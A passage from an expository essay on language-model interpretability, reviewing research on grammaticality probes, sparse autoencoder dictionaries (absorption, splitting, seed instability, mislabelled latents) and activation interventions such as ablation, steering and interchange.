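A model can use a property that fails this test. For example, a probe could read grammatical number from a random network by recognising words, yet trained models use number to choose verb forms. The film reviews also do not rule out that BERT represents sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers and might have been significant in a larger sample.

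The paper reports that other methods, including sparse autoencoders, have also produced plausible explanations of random networks. It distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on chance, such as which sentences the researchers happened to use.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly. A linear probe may fail, for example, because the model doesn't encode the property along a direction.
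- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: researchers measure whether a property is decodable, for instance, and report that the model computes it.

Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and random networks expose many of the mismatches, but neither solves non-identifiability, which the paper calls the deepest problem. For probes, it recommends restricting the kinds of explanation allowed, for example to linear or very small classifiers. Like the criteria for choosing between phonemic analyses, this restriction can force a choice even if nothing in the model favours one probe over the others. Interventions have a further difficulty, since a model may contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behaviour.

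### Probes for grammaticality

Two studies from 2026 examine grammaticality, a property central to Chomsky's work, under stricter controls. Chomsky argued in the 1950s that being grammatical is different from being probable. People often make mistakes like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", while many grammatical sentences are so odd that nobody says them. Language models learn to predict probable text, so some linguists have doubted that they can represent the difference.

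In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They trained linear probes in six models to separate the originals from the damaged copies. Then they tested the probes on examples written to illustrate particular errors, such as "The cats licked itself".

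In Gemma-2-9B, the probe scored the grammatical sentence of a pair higher 88% of the time, while the model gave it the higher probability 75% of the time. For comparisons between any grammatical sentence and any ungrammatical one, which may differ in length and vocabulary, the probe was correct 79% of the time and probability 58%. Probability did better on some constructions, including sentences that leave out repeated words.

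Wang and colleagues also tested pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which are both grammatical but not equally plausible. The probes were worse than probability at picking the more plausible sentence, as expected if they respond to grammar. Probes trained only on English worked to some extent in other languages. In Swedish, the Gemma-2-9B probe ranked 83% of sentences correctly, compared with 66% for probability. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well.

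Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, studied 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They found each probe's direction by subtracting the average activation for ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones. They counted a probe as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes with shuffled labels and the difference was at least five percentage points. Probes trained on examples from linguistics papers and a textbook succeeded on 13% of the 67 test sets in the smallest model and 94% in Qwen3-14B.

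Several of Li and Kim's controls test rival explanations. "These dogs likes to jump" becomes ungrammatical only at "likes", and probes found a signal at such words but not just before them. Probes trained on one construction also worked on others. Excluding all cases where the training and test sentences illustrated the same phenomenon lowered the success rate at the end of the sentence by only about two points on average.

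To separate grammar from probability, Li and Kim trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, whereas a probe that tracked probability would have given the wrong answers. Transfer to other languages varied more. In Llama models, probes trained on English did almost as well on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin as probes trained on the language itself, but in Qwen3-4B they did much worse. A probe can also succeed in Li and Kim's sense with only modest accuracy. In the five models with the strongest signals, the English probes averaged 66.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

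These studies show whether a feature can be decoded, which is one of the four questions about whether it is real. A random network probably could not produce the same results, because recognising individual words would not help a probe trained on "The cats licked itself" detect the mistake in "These dogs likes to jump".

These studies offer less evidence that another method would find the same unit. Two kinds of training data and two kinds of probe gave similar results, but Wang and colleagues mostly used middle layers and Li and Kim used the last one, so they may not have found the same direction. Wang and colleagues also found that probes could judge grammaticality fairly well from a random selection of the numbers in the activations. The information seems to be spread widely, in which case a probe could use many different directions to judge grammaticality.

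The controls make "probability" and "plausibility" unlikely labels for what the probes detect, but don't establish that "grammaticality" is exactly right. Li and Kim found that grammar probes worked on other grammatical constructions in 56% of cases, and on properties such as plausibility and truth in 11%. They concluded that the probes' directions mix grammaticality with a weaker signal of how acceptable a sentence is in general. Another possible label is "carelessly written text", since one mistake in a document makes others more likely and a model could predict text better by tracking this.

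Neither study establishes that the models use the information the probes detect. Li and Kim suggest that some of this information may never reach the model's output, because probes and the model's probabilities succeed on different constructions. One could test whether a model uses the information by moving its activations in the ungrammatical direction while it writes and checking whether it makes more grammatical mistakes.

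## What a learned dictionary of features shows

A probe can find only properties that someone has already thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so it could in principle find properties nobody expected. But researchers still decide what the SAE is trained to do, how many latents it has and how to name them, and these decisions affect what it finds.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

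An SAE has two parts. The encoder converts an activation, x, into a list, z, with one value for each latent. The decoder uses that list to rebuild the activation as closely as it can:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training sets the weights W and the constants b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. If latent 12 is 3, latent 40 is 0.5 and the rest are zero, then the rebuilt activation x̂ is three times latent 12's direction plus half of latent 40's direction, plus a constant.

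Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the values of all the latents and is weighted by λ. It favours a dictionary that uses only a few latents at a time. Each direction has a fixed length of 1, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions. Many newer SAEs, known as TopK SAEs, replace the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping the k largest values for each token and setting the others to zero.

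*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes three dictionaries that Anthropic made by using SAEs on one of its commercial Claude models. The dictionaries have about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the originals, leaving up to 35% unexplained. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

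The label for a latent is based on the texts on which it is most active. For example, one latent that Templeton and colleagues present is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When there are millions of latents, a language model usually writes the labels and also scores them, for example by reading a label and predicting which new passages the latent will be active on.

### Six entries or nine

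An SAE assumes that the model's features are directions, because its decoder can only add directions together. The penalty assumes that few features apply to any one token, which is plausible for features like the Golden Gate Bridge but less so for features like whether a text is in English. Researchers also choose the number of latents. They usually choose far more than there are numbers in the activation, because they suspect that models use slightly overlapping directions to store more features than would fit at right angles. Templeton and colleagues present this idea, called superposition, as a hypothesis, along with the idea that features are directions.

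A small example shows how much these choices can matter. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) takes it from Lewis Smith, a critic of the strong form of the feature hypothesis. In the example, a model represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). Each colour and shape has its own direction of length 1, at right angles to all the others, and the activation for a blue square is the sum of "blue" and "square".

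A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, rebuilds all nine coloured shapes exactly. A blue square activates two latents with a value of 1 each, for a total of 2. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, also rebuilds all nine exactly. Its "blue square" direction lies halfway between "blue" and "square", and a blue square activates only that latent, with a value of √2, or about 1.41. If the SAE has room for nine latents, the penalty is therefore lower when it learns the combinations. A researcher would find a latent that is active on all blue squares and nothing else, and would label it accurately, but would never see a latent for blue, even though the model in this example builds its activations from "blue" and "square".

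The nine-entry dictionary is like Evans's list theory, and the six-entry dictionary is like his word theory. His test of learning also applies here. If researchers kept all blue triangles out of the SAE's training data, a dictionary of six could still rebuild the activation for a blue triangle. A dictionary of the other eight combinations could only approximate it, because every entry that contains blue also contains a circle or a square.

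### Animals and dogs

Real concepts often form hierarchies, which cause a related problem. Suppose a model has a direction for "animal" and another for "dog", again at right angles. Every dog is an animal, so the activation for a dog contains both directions. Suppose also that out of every 100 tokens, 5 concern dogs and 20 concern other animals.

The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction. The "animal" latent is active on 25 tokens and the "dog" latent on 5, so their values add up to 30. An SAE can lower this total by keeping "animal" inactive on dogs and using a second latent whose direction combines "animal" and "dog". The first latent then contributes 20 and the second 5 × 1.41, for a total of about 27, and the dictionary still rebuilds every activation exactly. This is called absorption because the dog latent has absorbed part of the animal feature, so the first latent looks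 like a latent for animals but is inactive on dogs.

With more latents, the dictionary may also have separate latents for cats, horses and birds but none for animals in general, which is called splitting. Splitting can be harmless, since a researcher who finds the separate latents can group them again. Absorption is harder to notice because the "animal" label fits nearly every text on which the latent is active. The mistakes are texts about animals on which it is inactive, and few people look at those.

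In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) produced absorption in an SAE trained on a small artificial dataset built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE showed absorption, as in the dog example. The paper also proves that absorption lowers the loss in such cases.

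Chanin and colleagues then looked at Gemma-2-2b, where an SAE had a latent that seemed to respond to words beginning with *s*. It was inactive on "short", although a linear probe could read the first letter of "short" from the same activation and the model could spell the word. Instead, a latent that responded to forms of the word "short" was active, and its direction contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Removing this latent made the model much worse at naming the first letter, but removing it had little effect if they first took the small component out of its direction. So the model used the first letter of "short", and the information was in a latent that no one would have labelled "starts with S".

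Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. It was more common in SAEs with more latents, or with fewer latents active at once. They warn that this makes latents unreliable for tracking behaviour such as deception, since a latent might fail to activate in particular cases for no apparent reason.

### What the loss predicts by itself

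Researchers might take splitting as a sign that language models don't represent general categories. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues against this by deriving conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy, whatever the data. The derivation uses only the loss with its two terms. For a pair of latents, A and B, one condition comes to this:

lowest B / mean B ≤ 1 − cos θ ≤ highest B / mean B

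"Lowest B" and "highest B" are the minimum and maximum values of latent B on tokens where A is inactive, and "mean B" is B's average over all tokens. θ is the angle between the two directions, and its cosine is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

Let A be "animal" and B be "dog". Wherever "animal" is inactive, "dog" is inactive too, so its lowest and highest values there are both 0. The condition can then hold only if cos θ is 1, which would make the two latents identical, so no optimal dictionary can contain both. The pair that results from absorption easily meets the condition. The dog latent is often active when the latent for other animals is not, and it then reaches 20 times its average value, while 1 − cos θ is only about 0.29.

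The loss also explains other oddities. Some SAEs contain pairs of latents with opposite directions, each active on a large share of tokens. Dorrell shows that if data vary along a single line and are at their lowest value less than half the time, the best dictionary splits the line into a positive and a negative latent, because a latent's value can't be negative. The loss also sets no limit on splitting. With unlimited latents, it is lowest when each activation has its own latent pointing straight at it, with activations in the same direction sharing one.

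Dorrell checked whether about 3,700 latents from an SAE for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, obey the condition for pairs. He found no violations in the kind of English text the SAE had been trained on, but some in French and German Wikipedia articles and in computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words in English was active through much of the French text, including every time a certain grammatical latent was active. So an SAE can fail the condition, and the dictionary fits both the model and the SAE's training text.

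These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they apply to the plain penalty rather than to TopK and other newer designs. Trained SAEs may also fall short of the optimum. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, built artificial activations, each with 64 numbers, from 256 known features and trained 200 SAEs on them. The SAEs rebuilt the activations almost perfectly, but none recovered all the features, and none merged a pair of features as the theory predicts. They used at least ten times as many latents at once as there were features present. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference. The test was hard because there were four times as many features as numbers in each activation, but the result is still a good reason not to treat accurate reconstruction as evidence that an SAE has found a model's features.

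### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

A good label isn't sufficient evidence either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs against a random-network baseline, as other researchers have done with probes. For Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they trained SAEs on the trained model and on three versions with random weights, one of which kept the trained embeddings. They also ran a control that gave a word new random numbers each time it occurred.

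A language model wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE. It then predicted, from the label alone, whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones on which the latent was active. In the largest model, the scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

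The control suggests the same explanation as for probes. A random network still gives each word its own numbers, so "the word 'coffee'" can be an accurate label for one of its latents. A high score therefore shows that a label describes when a latent is active, but not that the model learned anything. Heap and colleagues did find that latents in later layers of trained models were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract properties, while those in random networks remained tied to one or a few tokens.

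Labels can also be wrong about when a latent is active. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and a published set of SAEs with about 32,000 latents per layer. Some latents worked well. One in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on "espresso" and "cappuccino" and on German and Japanese translations of the same passage, but not on unrelated sentences. When they increased its value, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee rather than a margarita.

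Another latent, in layer 29, had the label "references to coffee" but was also active on "coffin", because it responded to the letters "coff". Decreasing its value made the model write about a casket instead of a coffin at a funeral, which fitted the letters and not the label. A latent labelled "Morocco" responded to other words containing "mor", and one labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" was just as active on the exposure of a photograph.

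Coffee comes up far more often than coffins, so the passages given to the labelling model were probably all about coffee. Those passages could not have shown whether the latent responds to the word's meaning or to its first four letters. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so their study doesn't measure how common such mistakes are. It shows that two latents with nearly the same label can respond to quite different things, and that a few well-chosen sentences are enough to tell them apart.

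### Different seeds

If an SAE finds the features a model really has, training it again should give the same result. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160m. They used the same data in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. An algorithm paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner, which is an angle of about 45 degrees or less.

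Only 42% of the latents were shared between the two SAEs. In a much larger SAE for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in the other eight. Many unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to something unrelated. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a list of the features a model truly uses.

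Agreement depends on the design. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and the plain sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found better agreement with that penalty than with TopK. Some researchers think the problem can largely be solved. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reported an average similarity of 0.80 between the paired latents of TopK SAEs with suitable design choices, and argued that researchers should routinely measure consistency.

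Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each, and counted how often each latent reappeared. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, though the matching rule was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder directions. About half the latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer.

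Removing some of the stable latents damaged the rebuilt activations, and the model's predictions from them, far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Labels for unstable latents were more likely than labels for stable ones to contain the word "substring" (39% against 11%) and less likely to contain "phrase" (4% against 32%). More training reduced the instability only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

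Measuring stability also reveals a failure that label scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the labels could still score well, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. A latent that reappears in nearly every training run is therefore unlikely to be a product of random weights.

They also built more stable SAEs by pooling latents from several runs, keeping those that reappeared most often, and training briefly from that starting point. These SAEs rebuilt activations nearly as well as ordinary ones. Using the plain penalty also eliminated nearly all the unstable latents, but with about the same number of latents active, the resulting SAEs explained only 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

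These fixes make SAEs more useful, because researchers can build on one another's results only if they are talking about the same latents. The fixes are weaker evidence that the latents are the model's own units, because training again with a new seed can reveal an accident of one run but not a bias that all the runs share. Every run uses the same loss, and if that loss favours "blue square" over "blue", every run may end up with "blue square".

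### Different sizes

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic (indivisible). To test for completeness, they trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If an added latent made the rebuilt activations more accurate, it carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If accuracy fell, the smaller SAE already had that information, which was now being counted twice.

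Many latents in the larger dictionaries had no close counterpart in a smaller one, so small dictionaries are incomplete. For instance, 657 of the latents in the dictionary of 1,536 had no close counterpart in the dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Many other latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in a smaller one, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square".

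Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first to find out whether such latents could be divided. This "meta-SAE" used about four of its 2,304 entries to rebuild each of the first SAE's 49,152 latents. The latent for Albert Einstein split into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital *E*. Given only the labels of the parts, a language model could pick the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

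This is good evidence against the idea that latents in large dictionaries are atomic, but the parts may not be any more basic. The second SAE has a sparsity constraint like the first, which would push it to break any set of directions into a small number of parts. It also accounted for only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions. "Famous German scientist" also describes Max Planck, so whatever makes the latent specific to Einstein may lie in the remaining 45%. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found canonical units, and are unsure whether any exist. They recommend choosing the size of the dictionary to suit the task.

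### The case for atomic features

The most developed reply to these doubts is a theory with predictions that could have failed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that a model builds its activations from a fixed set of features, or atoms, with at most K present at a time. They prove that if the data are varied enough, these atoms are the only efficient dictionary. No other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer entries active at a time, and one with fewer entries in total must sometimes use at least twice as many at once.

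The theorem requires every set of K features to occur together, with strengths that vary independently. The nine coloured shapes don't meet these conditions, because red never occurs with blue, and colour and shape always have the same strength. So they don't contradict the theorem, even though a dictionary of combinations needs only one active entry for each shape and a dictionary of colours and shapes needs two. If some squares were a stronger blue than others, the single "blue square" direction could no longer fit them all. How far the theorem applies to a language model therefore depends on how freely its features combine, and some combinations are impossible, such as a dog that isn't an animal.

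Real SAEs are too small to hold every atom, so Peng and colleagues also proved what they call the recovery principle. A dictionary of limited size should recover the atoms most common in its training data, and larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones. They extended this to simple hierarchies and tested three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for tasks such as search. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents.

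The first prediction was that latents in small dictionaries would also appear in larger ones. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger one. The second was that dictionaries trained on different texts would overlap. Between 26% and 59% of their directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most.

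The third prediction is the most surprising because it implies that splitting should reverse once dictionaries are large enough. As dictionaries grew, their best latent for the initial letter *a* became worse at detecting it, because latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" took over some of the cases. In still larger dictionaries, the best latent improved again. The decline disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents at once as the largest ones, so they suspect that splitting comes mainly from too tight a limit on the number of active latents.

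This seems to conflict with Dorrell's result that no optimal dictionary can contain both "animal" and "dog". The difference probably comes from how each loss enforces sparsity. Dorrell analysed a penalty on the sum of the latents' values, where a second active latent always adds to the penalty. Peng and colleagues used a fixed limit, where a second latent adds no penalty if it fits within the limit. If so, whether a dictionary contains a latent for animals depends partly on how the analyst chose to enforce sparsity, even if the model has such a feature.

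The theory fits the evidence from different seeds. It predicts that common atoms will turn up in every run and rare ones only in some, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents were active more than twice as often as unstable ones. But Peng and colleagues tested embedding models, and a model that predicts the next word might organise its activations differently. Their tests also concern which directions recur, and a direction could recur every time without affecting what a model writes.

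### Whether several dictionaries can be right

Some researchers accept that different SAEs learn different features but deny that this is a fault. Gerasimov and colleagues found that although individual unstable latents rarely reappeared across runs, as a group they covered much the same region of activation space each time. Similarly, one person might describe a town's position on a map by its distances north and east of a landmark, and another by its distances north-east and south-east. None of their directions match, but both correctly describe positions on the same flat surface.

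Gerasimov and colleagues checked this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features. Eighty had their own directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises in the same way. Usha Bhalla and colleagues have similarly argued that a concept with several dimensions can have several valid dictionaries, so we should expect different seeds to produce different dictionaries.

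This defence resembles Chao's view that several phonemic analyses of Mandarin can all be correct. However, his analyses all predicted the same pronunciations, whereas two dictionaries rarely reconstruct activations with exactly the same errors.

The defence is convincing for properties that vary along several dimensions, but it limits what researchers can claim. If two sets of latents describe the same region equally well, researchers have found the region, and they shouldn't treat any one latent in it as the model's unit. The defence also doesn't show that every disagreement is harmless. In the artificial data, the twenty crowded features were real, but the SAEs recovered the plane without recovering them. Similarly, a model's later layers might respond to only one direction within a region. Rebuilding activations more accurately would not reveal which direction that was, because the loss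 doesn't measure what the later layers do.

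## What changing a model's activations shows

To find out which directions affect the later layers, researchers have to change an activation and then run the rest of the model. They can do this by ablation, steering or interchange, and a positive result means something different for each method.

### Removing, adding and swapping

Let h be the activation at one token, and v a direction of length 1 that may carry grammatical number. The product h·v measures how far the activation extends along v. The new activation, h′, is then:

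- Ablation: h′ = h − (h·v)v
- Steering: h′ = h + αv
- Interchange: h′ = h + (s·v − h·v)v

Ablation sets the amount of the direction v in an activation h to zero. Some researchers set it to its average over many texts instead, because zero may be an unusual value. Steering adds an amount α of v that the researcher chooses. Interchange, which many papers call activation patching, replaces the amount of v in h with the amount in s, an activation from another input. All three leave the part of h at right angles to v unchanged.

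Suppose activations have only two numbers and v is (0.6, 0.8). The activation for "key" is (1, 0), which has a component of 0.6 along v, and the activation for "keys" is (8, 1), which has a component of 5.6. An interchange that replaces the 0.6 with 5.6 adds 5v to the activation for "key", giving (4, 4). Steering with α = 5 gives the same result, but the researcher chooses the 5 in steering, whereas in an interchange it comes from a real sentence.

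If ablating the direction v makes the model stop preferring "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", the model relies on something in that direction for such sentences. This could be grammatical number or whatever marks "keys" as a noun. If steering "key" along v makes the model prefer "are", a change in that direction is enough to produce a plural verb, though the model may not normally make that change. An interchange tests a more specific hypothesis because the verb must become singular or plural to match the value taken from the other sentence.

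### Matching a model to an algorithm

Causal abstraction makes this kind of hypothesis precise. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm with at least one intermediate variable and pairs the variable with part of the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing the variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, 2025).

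Here is an algorithm for agreement: store the number of the subject, then output "are" if it is plural and "is" if it is singular. A rival algorithm stores the number of the nearest noun. Suppose a researcher runs "The key to the cabinet" and replaces the stored value with the one from another phrase. The two algorithms then predict different verbs:

| Phrase that supplies the value | Subject algorithm | Nearest-noun algorithm |
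|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are |
| The lamps in the halls | are | are |

The researcher makes the same swaps in the network and calculates the share in which the network's most probable verb matches each column. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy. The last row doesn't distinguish the two algorithms, but it tests whether the value encodes grammatical number in general or only information about the word "keys".

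*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that matching outputs don't show where the network keeps each variable. Stricter versions of causal abstraction therefore give each variable its own part of the network, with no overlap. This is similar to requiring a causal common factor, except that the factor's value must also determine the output in the right way.

Causal abstraction also makes precise the claim that a model treats "chase cats" as a unit of "dogs chase cats". The model would need a part whose value represents the whole verb phrase. Replacing that value with the one from "cats fear dogs" would make the model continue as if it had read "dogs fear dogs". The rival grammar predicts a part that represents "dogs chase" instead.

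Researchers rarely know the right direction in advance. Distributed alignment search finds one by keeping the model fixed and training v until interchanges along v produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The training therefore optimises for the result that the researcher hopes to report, which causes some of the problems described below.

### What interventions have found about grammar

Solinsky and Pakhomov combined ablation-like resets with interchanges to trace grammatical number through Pythia-70m. They didn't rely on "is" and "are" alone, because a latent might affect that pair by making a phrase like "is running" more likely. They measured the model's preference over 367 pairs of verb forms, and scored each latent by how far its value from the matching sentence moved that preference:

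strength = (preference after the swap − preference before) / (preference in the matching sentence − preference before)

A strength of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it had as much effect as changing the noun itself. More latents were active on plural nouns than had any effect on the verb.

In sentences like "The men that the dog bites", eight latents for the plural passed the test. Setting one of them to its singular value moved the preference by 20% to 64%, depending on the latent. These percentages add up to 360%, so they can't be separate shares of one effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs split some features into several overlapping latents, in which case each swap removes part of what the others carry. Setting one of the eight to its plural value for a singular noun moved the preference by only 3% to 21%. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, adding the plural through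 the main latent had a larger effect (69%) than removing it (46%).

Ablation also explained some of Pythia-70m's mistakes. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but a latent for the earlier plural noun stays active and makes a plural verb more likely. Removing that latent increased the model's preference for the singular verb.

In another part of the study, Solinsky and Pakhomov trained an SAE on the numbers an attention head uses to search earlier tokens, to learn how the head finds the subject. When ablated, 11.04% of the SAE's latents weakened the link between noun and verb by more than half, but so did 11.62% of random directions. They abandoned this SAE because its latents did no better than the random control.

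Verbs agree with their subjects, determiners with their nouns ("these keys"), and pronouns with the nouns they refer to ("The girls hurt themselves"). In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) asked whether models use the same parts for these different kinds of agreement. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters on BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of sentence pairs, with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence in each pair. For each set, they selected the 1% of units (individual numbers in the activations) whose size differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

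The selection was consistent. Units selected using one half of the set overlapped by 63% to 95% with those selected using the other half, compared with 1% by chance. Setting the selected units to zero lowered the models' accuracy on the same construction by an average of 7.61 percentage points, while zeroing random units lowered it by 1.68. The drop from zeroing the selected units varied widely between models, from 20.91 points in Gemma to 0.76 in DeepSeek.

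Different tests of agreement between determiner and noun shared 69% of their units on average, compared with 40% for subjects and verbs, 23% for pronouns, and 2% for quantifiers such as "every". But some of these tests are nearly duplicates. Two determiner tests that differ only in which word is wrong shared 86%. Overlap between an agreement category and all other categories averaged 8% to 10%, which is low but higher than for any category outside agreement. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category for the models, and they found the same pattern in Russian and Chinese. But they chose the units by correlation, so the overlap between sets is also correlational. A more direct test would be to remove the units for determiners and see whether the models get worse at agreement between subjects and verbs.

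Interchanges provide that kind of test for another family of constructions. In "I wonder who the man liked", the object of "liked" is missing from its usual place, and the listener understands "who" as the object. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place the gap. "It was the boy that the man liked" also has a filler and a gap, and most theories treat the two sentences as cases of the same phenomenon.

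Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, studied seven filler-gap constructions in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that carried the filler from "I wonder who the man liked" into "I wonder if the man liked". When the interchange succeeds, the model expects a full stop instead of "him". They trained directions on six constructions and tested them on the seventh.

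They also tested the directions on two controls. One was agreement between subject and verb, which spans a similar distance but involves no gap. The other contrasted "the man ran" with "the man liked", where the model must also choose between a full stop and "him". In single-clause sentences, the effect on the seventh construction was significantly larger than the effect on either control at every position.

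We would not expect this transfer if the model used a separate mechanism for each of the seven constructions. But the sharing was uneven. Interchanges worked better when both fillers were animate or both inanimate, a difference that is not part of the usual grammatical accounts. Rare constructions tended to benefit most from directions trained on other constructions. Directions trained on one-clause sentences also worked poorly around the first verb of two-clause sentences. Boguraev and colleagues leave open how regular a model's behaviour must be before it counts as following a rule, and note that people's grammar may be equally uneven.

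The search for a general detector of bad grammar has mostly failed. Probes can read grammaticality from activations, but Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, wanted to know whether particular latents respond to a violation and make the sentence less probable. In six models, they selected latents that were more active on ungrammatical sentences and ablated them. They required three results in the same layer:

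- Ungrammatical sentences become more probable, and by more than when the researchers ablate random latents.
- Grammatical sentences stay about as probable as before.
- Ungrammatical sentences end up more probable than grammatical ones, again compared with the random control.

The latents passed the first test for 6 to 13 of the 13 kinds of violation, depending on the model. They passed all three tests with statistical significance for only one kind, and only in GPT-2. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, ablating the latents raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical sentences by 0.23, so the latents evidently affected the probability of sentences in general.

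The third test is stricter than the hypothesis requires. A detector that supplied only part of a model's preference for good grammar would fail it, because the model would still prefer grammatical sentences after the ablation. For agreement between determiner and noun, ablation helped ungrammatical sentences nearly four times as much as grammatical ones (0.19 against 0.05), but the result still failed the test. Hardy and Padó also suggest that the detectors may be spread over several layers or may have been absorbed by other latents. So the study counts against a single set of clean detectors, but not against models using grammaticality in a less tidy form.

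### Values outside the normal range

Because the researcher chooses α, steering can produce activations that no text would produce. In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B by setting latents for linguistic properties to 10. One past-tense latent was in layer 8, where their latents for English word forms normally peaked at about 0.35, so the value they used was nearly thirty times that peak.

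A language model judged whether the resulting text showed more of the property. It found more similes in 72% of cases when the latents for similes were set to 10, but also in 52% when random latents were set to 10. For politeness, the figures were 60% and 32%. Jing and colleagues suspect that the interventions distorted these judgements by changing the overall quality of the text.

Random controls are therefore essential. They can show how much of an effect is specific to the chosen latent, but not that the model ever uses the latent in this way. Checking the latent's unaltered values, as Solinsky and Pakhomov did, helps with that. An interchange also helps because it takes its value from a real text, but the resulting combination of values can still be new. In the example with "key" and "keys", the interchange produced (4, 4), which is unlike either original activation, and later layers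 may respond to it in an unusual way.

### Backups and duplicates

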